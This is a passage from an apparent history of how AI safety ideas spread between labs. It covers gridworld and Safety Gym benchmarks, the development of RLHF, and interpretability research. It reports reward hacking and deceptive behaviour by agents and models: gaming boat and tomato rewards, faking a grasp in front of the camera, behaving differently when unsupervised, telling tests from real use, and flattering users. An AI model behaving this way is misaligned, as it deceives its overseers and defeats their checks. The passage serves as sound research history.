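Suppose carpets made up 2 per cent of the factory's floors and make up 40 per cent of the office's. Each carpet example then counts 20 times. This gives a few examples a very large influence, which makes the result unreliable. If the factory had no pets, there are no pet examples to reweight. The method also assumes that carpets should be treated the same way in both places.

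### What a list of questions gives a rival

Most of these problems were not new, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. Safe exploration, for example, already had a sizable literature. The paper brought together work from several fields and gave researchers in different labs common names for the problems. It also reduced the problems to small experiments that researchers could run on the systems of 2016, without waiting for more advanced AI.

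There is less evidence that the paper made safety research respectable, and much of it comes from people involved. Amodei told his interviewer that Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher known for doubting long-term risks, had said in the press that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei also said that since he joined OpenAI, several people had approached him about working on the problems. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed industry labs' efforts to foster collaboration, but she had given the authors detailed comments on the paper.

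A list of problems helps a rival decide what to study, but it doesn't make a precaution easier to adopt until someone turns one of those problems into a working method. Amodei and colleagues described many of their remedies as preliminary and thought reward hacking would be very difficult to solve fully. No lab was required to use any of these remedies.

### Tests at DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind released a set of safety tests in November 2017. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) says the tests built on a recent shift towards experiments and gives *Concrete Problems* as the example. The accompanying paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), describes nine worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells.

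Each world has a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures whether the agent did the task safely. In one world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, that route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable and scores 43 on both. An agent that maximizes only its visible reward will therefore choose the unsafe route.

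Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. The table shows the worlds that match problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety."

| Problem | Test | What the two agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reach a goal past a movable box | Pushed the box into a corner |
| Reward hacking | Sail laps around a track, with a reward for each arrow crossed | Moved back and forth instead of completing laps |
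| Reward hacking | Water tomatoes, with a reward for each one that looks watered | Put on a bucket that made every tomato look watered |
| Scalable oversight | None | |
| Safe exploration | Cross an island without touching water | Learned the route, but entered the water more than 100 times |
| Distributional shift | Reach a goal after a lake of lava has moved by one cell | Often walked into the lava or got stuck against a wall |

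Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight because it was harder to represent in a grid. They added problems that were not on the 2016 list, including whether an agent behaves differently when no supervisor is present. Both agents took a forbidden shortcut only when nobody would punish them. These failures were unsurprising, since neither algorithm could discover what the hidden function measured. Researchers could use the tests to compare later algorithms, and DeepMind released the code for anyone to use.

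OpenAI's adoption of these ideas is better evidence that they spread between competitors than DeepMind's, because Google owned both DeepMind and Google Brain. In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robots and obstacle courses for studying safe exploration. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei cited both the 2016 paper and DeepMind's gridworlds. They pointed out that only one of the gridworlds was for safe exploration, and built 18 environments for studying the problem. In these, a robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects.

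Safety Gym treats safety as a limit on what the agent may do. The agent seeks the highest reward *J*ᵣ that it can get while keeping its cost *J*꜀, usually the number of steps with an unsafe contact, at or below a chosen limit *d*. One way to train it is to maximize

*J*ᵣ − λ(*J*꜀ − *d*)

Here λ is the penalty for unsafe contacts. It rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it. In OpenAI's example of a self-driving car, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine for each collision until the car meets that rate. With a fixed fine, a car that earned enough from each trip might drive recklessly and pay the fines.

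Ray and colleagues measured the final reward, the final cost and the average cost over the whole of training. The average cost includes harm done while learning, which a test of the finished agent would miss. Adding the adjustable penalty to PPO, a common algorithm that otherwise ignores safety, cut the average cost to about a quarter and brought the final cost close to the limit, but the agent earned only 24 per cent of the reward it earned without the penalty. Another method, constrained policy optimization, kept 78 per cent of the reward but went well over the limit.

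This loss of reward is an alignment tax, measured on simple simulated robots. Part of it is unavoidable because going around obstacles takes longer, but a better algorithm might recover the rest. Shared tests let any lab compare how much reward different algorithms lose. OpenAI hoped they would also make it easier for developers to collaborate on safety. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning (2022)* lists both Safety Gym and the gridworlds among the field's benchmarks. However, neither set of tests shows whether any lab made a product safer.

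### Authors who changed labs

These ideas also reached competitors through personal contact. Amodei had moved from Google to OpenAI by August 2016, and he said in his interview that he planned to test the paper's problems on real systems there while still collaborating with Google. Three years later he co-wrote the Safety Gym paper with two others. At DeepMind, three researchers who helped write the gridworlds paper, Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau and Victoria Krakovna, had commented on the 2016 paper before it came out. These ties make it hard to separate the effect of publication from that of personal contact.

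Olah also moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and continued his interpretability work there. Anthropic's founders told the Future of Life Institute that most of the company's employees at the time had worked together before, at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere. They named *Concrete Problems* among the group's earlier projects.

Christiano influenced Anthropic from outside. In late 2022, he and one of Anthropic's founders discussed a policy under which a company would test its models at set levels of capability and add safeguards as the models became more capable. They thought competitors would be less willing to adopt the policy if it came from one company, so Christiano designed it himself. Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his.

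A lab can leave the details of how it builds its products out of a safety paper, but it can't control what a researcher shares after joining a competitor. Amodei had helped create GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models (Fortune, 2023), so he took knowledge of capability research to Anthropic as well as ideas about safety.

### Near-term accidents and more capable systems

The 2016 agenda can be criticized for concentrating on accidents with ordinary machine learning systems, when the greatest danger might come from systems far more capable than people. That year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, started with future systems instead. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* addresses how to make general-purpose ones act as their designers intend, and organizes its agenda around six potential problems with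 highly capable AI.

Amodei and colleagues had avoided what they called "extreme scenarios", which they thought led to speculative and imprecise discussion. They expected experiments on existing systems to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Amodei told his interviewer that Bostrom's scenarios were largely the same five problems in a much more powerful system. He called his disagreement with people who worked on those scenarios tactical. An experiment can show that a system has one part of a suspected problem but not another, and researchers can then improve the next experiment.

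This defense is weaker if more capable systems fail in ways that simpler ones can't. For example, the paper proposes "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal an agent trying to hack its reward, but warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize them and do its damage elsewhere. An experiment on a less capable agent would not show this failure. It has become a practical concern now that some models can tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026.

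An Anthropic co-founder has since said that the paper's list of problems has not "held up that well" and that these were probably not the right problems. He still considered the paper important for building agreement that safety was worth taking seriously.

Reward hacking, at least, remains a problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) cite OpenAI's own 2025 report of chat models that flattered or agreed with users too readily. They treat this as reward hacking in RLHF, where a model exploits errors in the reward model, the network that predicts people's preferences. This behavior is also a failure of scalable oversight, because the reward model replaces human judgments that are too expensive to collect for every answer.

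Çağatan and Zhao also tested four language models on text versions of DeepMind's gridworlds, without telling them the goal. On the boat track, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini moved back and forth across one arrow, much as the 2017 agents had, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The unclear task explains part of the problem. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but stayed far below the 48 that the Thinking model scored without being told.

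Çağatan and Zhao found that training smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward did not solve the problem. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models settled on the first strategy they found that earned reward and never discovered the safe one.

Results on the other problems were mixed. All four models avoided the water on the island, but they had already finished training, so this did not test safe exploration in the original sense. In the box-pushing world, the gap between visible reward and hidden score was fairly small. The lava world, which tested distributional shift, was the hardest test in which the visible reward matched the real goal. GPT-5-mini averaged −34 there, against a possible score of about 40, partly because it misjudged its position on the grid.

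## Learning from human preferences: a method built by two rival labs

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an agent on a task for which nobody can write a good reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict the person's choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind later used to turn language models into assistants.

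Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the new method, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the method was one answer to the problem of scalable oversight described in that paper. A person can easily tell whether a robot has scrambled an egg, but would struggle to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Demonstrating the task doesn't always work either, because people can't show a robot how to move a body very unlike their own. They also can't score everything an agent does in training, which may take thousands of hours. Earlier researchers had trained agents from human comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues reduced the amount of human feedback needed enough to make the approach practical with deep neural networks.

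### How the method works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to earn a high score from the reward model.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip or calls a tie. If the person can't compare the two, the software discards the pair.
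3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the choices the person has made so far.

As the reward model improves, the agent learns to behave differently, and the person then compares clips of the new behavior.

The reward model gives a score to each moment in a clip. If the scores in the two clips add up to *S*₁ and *S*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

exp(*S*₁) / (exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂))

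Suppose clip 1 totals 2 and clip 2 totals 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the totals. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

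Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In this example the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. A choice the model rated unlikely therefore changes the scores more than one it rated likely.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the person chooses at random 10 per cent of the time. This assumption lowers the 73 per cent prediction to 71 per cent and limits every prediction to at most 95 per cent.

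The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent numerical scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned from scores. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In the main experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the real reward from the agent and used it only to measure the results. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips. In total, the comparisons took between 30 minutes and five hours per task.

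On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for agents to nearly match those trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues also tried synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher real reward. With 1,400 of these, agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward, possibly because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually comes just before success.

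The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, contractors favored any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), counted Breakout as a failure too. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so some of the differences between games may be due to luck.

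The labor for an Atari game would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about $25. With the two costs so close, saving more human time would not have made training much cheaper.

The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, making about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand. That function also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

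When people compared clips only at the beginning of training, the agent playing the table tennis game Pong exploited the learned reward. It learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and sometimes kept the ball going back and forth in extremely long rallies. The reward model overestimated the value of this play because people had never judged anything like it. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

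Continued feedback doesn't help if the agent fools the person giving it. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved the problem in this task. But an agent trained on human approval can gain by looking successful whenever the person can't see the difference.

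### What each lab contributed

Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the paper at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind. Brown had moved to Google Brain by the time the team presented the paper at a conference that December. Neither lab published a breakdown of who designed the algorithm or ran which experiments. The team ran the tasks through OpenAI Gym, a public toolkit for reinforcement learning, and trained the Atari agents with an algorithm that DeepMind researchers had published in 2016.

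Both labs indicated that they wanted to continue the collaboration. Leike and his co-authors at DeepMind wrote that safety research "needs to be open and collaborative" so that as many developers as possible adopt the best practices. OpenAI said the two labs planned to keep working together on long-term AI safety. Neither said what it would do if the method became commercially valuable, probably because the question was easy to leave aside while the method was being used on video games and simulated robots.

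Four researchers at DeepMind and two at OpenAI published another joint paper in 2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues), which addressed two weaknesses of the original method. An agent that begins by acting at random may never do anything worth preferring, and a person who only chooses between clips conveys just a few hundred bits of information an hour. Ibarz and colleagues had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player before learning from comparisons.

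This combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and in two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without them made no progress. Most runs used synthetic comparisons. Agents trained on comparisons from real people did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic ones in three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where people marked the agent down for dying although dying does not lower the game's score.

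Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward model stops learning. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games the agents found loopholes, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When the reward model kept learning from new comparisons, they found no lasting reward hacking, because a rater could mark down each exploit once the agent began using it.

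### From games to language

After 2018, each of the main papers in this line of research came from a single lab. OpenAI was the first of the three to apply the method to large language models, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (weights). Raters saw the beginning of a text with four possible continuations and picked the best one. The reward model started as a copy of the language model, so it did not have to learn English from the comparisons.

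A language model can easily exploit a reward model by producing strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, an idea they took from earlier work on dialogue. If *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, the full reward is

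*r* − β × log(π/ρ)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 3 and has become 100 times as likely as it was originally. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 and the full reward is 2.54. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 and the full reward is 0.7. In a test without any penalty, a model rewarded for positive text produced strings of repeated words.

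The method could change a model's style with only 5,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time when they wanted cheerful text and 86 per cent when they wanted vivid description.

Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues called it a "smart copier". Raters preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time, but they liked a program that copied the first three sentences even better. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and raters in a hurry can check for it quickly. The model learned to copy because raters rewarded it, though this was not quite what the researchers wanted.

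A programming error during this project reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Training then pushed the model toward the lowest ratings, while its English stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

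OpenAI released code, a smaller model and some of the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning rewards for language was important "both from a capability and safety perspective", so at least some of the method's developers saw it as more than safety research.

The next team at OpenAI blamed poor data for much of the trouble with summaries. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team collected comparisons in large batches, trained the raters carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

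The models summarized Reddit posts whose authors had written their own short summaries. Raters preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the authors' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model about ten times as large that had been trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, but length explained only a small part of their advantage over the authors.

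Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happened as they trained a model harder to score well on the reward model. The summaries improved at first, but with more training people liked them less, even though the predicted score kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The penalty for moving away from the original model delays this problem but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

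Training a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU is the type of chip most labs use for training), and the comparisons took raters thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend as much on collecting good demonstrations. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much from paying for more human work. They released 64,832 of the comparisons, so other labs could train a summarizing model without paying raters to produce them again.

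### InstructGPT

OpenAI next used the method on GPT-3, a model it was selling. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it often continued the text of a request instead of fulfilling it. When asked in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, for example, it wrote more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do what users asked, producing models it called InstructGPT.

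About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions in OpenAI's online test interface. The contractors wrote others. Training had three stages:

| Stage | What the contractors did | Training prompts | What OpenAI trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Wrote good answers | About 13,000 | GPT-3, to imitate the answers |
| Comparisons | Ranked four to nine answers to each prompt | 33,000 | A 6-billion-parameter reward model, to predict the rankings |
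| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,000 | The model from the demonstration stage, to score highly with the reward model |

Ranking saves time because it produces many comparisons at once. Four answers make six pairs, and nine make 36. The reward model learned from these pairs using the same formula as in 2017, but it gave each whole answer a single score instead of adding up scores for the moments in a clip. The last stage also used the penalty from Ziegler and colleagues.

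Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt began with text carefully chosen to make it follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

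These percentages measure how well the models served OpenAI's customers, not their general ability. Many of the test prompts were instructions, which GPT-3 was not designed to follow, but raters also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 per cent of the time. The collections contained mostly tasks with answers that a computer can check, whereas over half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or ideas. OpenAI knew what its customers asked for, which was an advantage its rivals could not get from the paper.

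The safety results were less consistent. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent less toxic text when a prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request it showed no improvement, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was no less biased on two standard tests. In training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first, and in most cases the model followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

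The contractors also decided what counted as a good answer. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Usually only one person judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that telling the contractors to reward humility had taught the model to hedge too much. For example, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

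Training for human preferences also lowered the model's scores on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that developers might choose a less safe model because it performed better.

They partly fixed this by mixing the original kind of training into the last stage, so the model kept training on next-word prediction with ordinary text while it learned to earn a high score from the reward model. This reduced the losses on all the tests, and raters liked the answers almost as much. The model then did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, the commonsense test, but still did worse on two reading tests and on translation. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model was less effective, because it lowered the reward considerably and performance on the two reading tests never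 fully recovered.

The extra training for the largest version took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. The demonstration stage and the final reinforcement learning run together took about 65 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. The comparison leaves out the contractors' pay and the experiments that came before the final run.

### Assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind

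Amodei and Brown, who had helped develop the method at OpenAI, took that experience to Anthropic. In 2021 Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic proposed using language assistants as a test bed for alignment research, and suggested that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI soon adopted these three aims in turn for judging InstructGPT.

Anthropic described its own use of RLHF a month after the InstructGPT paper, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Raters held conversations with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. In some conversations they picked the better answer, and in others they picked the worse one to draw out harmful behavior. About once a week, Anthropic retrained the reward model and the assistant with new comparisons. This applied the Pong experiment's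 lesson, that feedback has to keep up with what the model is doing, to a conversational assistant.

Bai and colleagues also found that reward grew approximately with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's answers differ from those of the original model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the divergence. Unlike OpenAI, they reported that the training improved scores on almost all standard language tests.

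DeepMind's version was an assistant called Sparrow, built on its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) replaced the general question of whether an answer is harmful with 23 specific rules. One prohibited threats, and another prohibited the model from claiming feelings or religious beliefs. A rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it and judged whether it had. DeepMind used these judgments to train a reward model that predicted rule violations, separate from the usual preference reward models.

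Sparrow could also search Google and show raters the passage behind an answer. This dealt with a weakness in the method since 2017: people can't reward accuracy if they don't know the facts. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 per cent of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. The training could also increase some social biases, which the rules did not cover because each rule applied to one answer at a time. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules would need to be expanded substantially before any real-world use.

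DeepMind's researchers drew openly on their rivals' papers. They followed OpenAI's cycle of collecting comparisons, retraining and collecting more. They also compared their design in detail with Anthropic's and borrowed Anthropic's three aims, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

As with *Concrete Problems*, the ideas also spread when researchers changed employers. Leike worked on the method at DeepMind in 2017 and by 2022 was one of the leaders of OpenAI's InstructGPT team. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI, where he co-wrote the 2018 and 2019 papers, to DeepMind, where he co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

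### ChatGPT and the method's later place

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, describing it as a sibling of InstructGPT trained with the same methods, apart from small changes in data collection. For the demonstrations, people wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. OpenAI announced ChatGPT in a short web post and did not publish a research paper with the data quantities or kind of measurements it had reported for InstructGPT.

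RLHF was still in wide use more than three years later. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues called it the main approach to fine-tuning AI models. They also listed problems that come from treating a person's approval as a sign of good behavior. Models may flatter users or give answers whose correctness is hard to judge. An answer can also be helpful in one context and harmful in another, and people may disagree about which it is.

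Some newer methods replace the human raters. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used feedback from an AI model to train for harmlessness. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gave a model a conversation and two possible answers, named a quality to judge them by, and told it to reply only with A or B. These choices can train a reward model just as human choices do. AI feedback is faster and cheaper than hiring people, but it includes the judging model's mistakes.

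Direct preference optimization, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, keeps the preference data but removes the separate reward model. It uses a consequence of the penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' method. For any reward *r*, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability π proportional to ρ × exp(*r*/β). Turning this around gives

*r* = β × log(π/ρ) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. The formula for human preferences can then use the language model's probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The difference in implied reward is log 2 − log ½, or log 4, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. Training adjusts the language model until such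 predictions fit the choices people made. This avoids the complicated reinforcement learning stage. But in the basic method the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new answers it begins to produce, which was also the weakness in the Pong experiment.

A third approach replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. DeepSeek used such checks to train the reasoning abilities of its R1 model, released in January 2025. It avoided learned reward models for this training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. But no automatic check can determine whether advice is tactful or a refusal is reasonable. DeepSeek still used reward models trained on preferences to improve R1's helpfulness and harmlessness in general conversation.

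## Interpretability published in the open, from Distill to Transformer Circuits

RLHF changes a model's behavior without showing how the model produces it. Raters judge finished answers, and a model can reach a good answer through a flawed process. Interpretability researchers study that process by working out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. From 2020, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published much of this work on public websites, where they could copy, extend and correct each other's methods.

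### The Circuits thread in Distill

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a typical image network, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive. Anyone with the weights can do this arithmetic, but it doesn't show what a neuron detects.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to find out by studying networks one neuron, and even one weight, at a time. All six authors worked at OpenAI, but their main example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. Their essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, with three claims that they called speculative:

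- Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a pattern of activity in a layer that stands for something, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It may be the activity of one neuron or a combination of several.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which compute some features from others.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The best-studied features were curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they adjusted an image to excite one of the neurons as much as possible, the result was a curve. Photographs and artificial images that strongly excited the neuron contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated a photograph, the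 neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

The other three arguments came from the weights. An earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, and each full detector takes input from them over a five-by-five grid of positions. The weights are positive where an early detector's orientation matches the direction of the curve at that point, and negative where it is opposed. Later neurons use the output to detect things like circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. A wrong account of the circuit should have produced neurons that detect something else, so this result is harder to achieve by luck than a match between a neuron and a label.

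Olah and colleagues had less evidence for the third claim. They also found curve detectors and one other simple feature in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but called this evidence anecdotal.

Some neurons did not correspond to a single feature. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. The researchers also found a car detector whose signal spread, in the next layer, over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and thought it let the network store more features than it had neurons.

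The thread's articles were free, and readers could repeat the experiments because Google's network was public. Many articles linked to notebooks, web pages of code that readers can run and change. In April 2020, OpenAI opened Microscope, a website showing what activates the neurons in the main layers of eight vision networks. Anyone could join the discussion in a public Slack channel. Olah and colleagues credited the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pushing them to study whole families of neurons, and Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, with pointing out that interpretability resembled a science that had not yet settled on its methods. OpenAI probably lost very little by being this open, since the network was another company's and several years old.

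Distill stopped in July 2021, when its editors announced a break of a year or possibly longer. The main cause was burnout, and competition between labs was not among their reasons. The volunteer editors reported that they had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article (Distill, 2021). They also had to coach authors whom they might then reject, and critics complained when the editors published their own work. By then they doubted that a journal's name made institutions take unusual formats more seriously, and they advised authors to publish on their own websites.

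### Induction heads

Olah had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic, which started the Transformer Circuits thread on its own website in December 2021. The thread kept Distill's interactive format but had no independent editors. For some articles, Anthropic asked outside researchers to comment and published their responses.

The new thread was about transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first article, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analyzed very small transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. In the two-layer models, it identified a circuit called an induction head, which continues repeated text.

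Suppose a model is given the text "Mira Okafor locked the shop. On the way home, Mira" and has to predict the next word. For simplicity, each word here counts as one token.

1. At "Okafor", a head in the first layer copies in information about the previous word. The position of "Okafor" now carries a label meaning "comes after Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", a head in the second layer compares the current word with the labels on all the earlier positions. The label on "Okafor" matches.
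3. That head copies "Okafor" forward, which makes it a more likely next word.

The circuit works even if the name never appeared in training, because it relies only on the current text. It needs two layers because the search in the second step uses the label from the first.

In March 2022, a larger group at Anthropic, including Olsson and Elhage, published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They trained 34 models and compared how well each predicted the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with at least two layers, the difference grew abruptly early in training, just as induction heads appeared. Changing the models' design to make the heads easier to form made the jump come earlier. Removing the heads from small trained models took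 away much of their in-context learning.

For the larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mostly correlational. Outsiders could not examine those models, which belonged to Anthropic. But a student can train a two-layer transformer, and researchers elsewhere soon found induction heads in open models such as GPT-2. Some also used the idea to design new kinds of model. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both articles, left Anthropic, released a free software library for such experiments, and later led the interpretability team at DeepMind.

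### More features than neurons

Anthropic returned to superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The toy network squeezes a list of features *x* into a shorter list of numbers *h*, then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights, *b* is an adjustment, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the network has only two numbers to represent five features, it keeps two features and drops the rest when the features are active most of the time. When each is rarely active, it keeps all five as directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

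To see why this works, suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Reading along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. If *b* is −0.31, the neighbors' readings drop to zero and the negative readings disappear. Feature 1 falls to 0.69, and larger weights would bring it back to 1.

When features 1 and 3 are active together, they interfere with each other, and both fall to 0.19 before the adjustment and to zero after it. Feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive but receives 0.31 from each, for a total of 0.62 before the adjustment and 0.31 after it. Superposition therefore works only if the features are rarely active together.

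Anthropic published a notebook with the article. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, then on OpenAI's alignment team, reproduced several of the plots, and Anthropic printed their comment at the end. A rival could check this result completely because it did not involve anyone's product. The result showed that superposition can happen but, for the same reason, left open how much occurs in a real language model.

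### Sparse autoencoders

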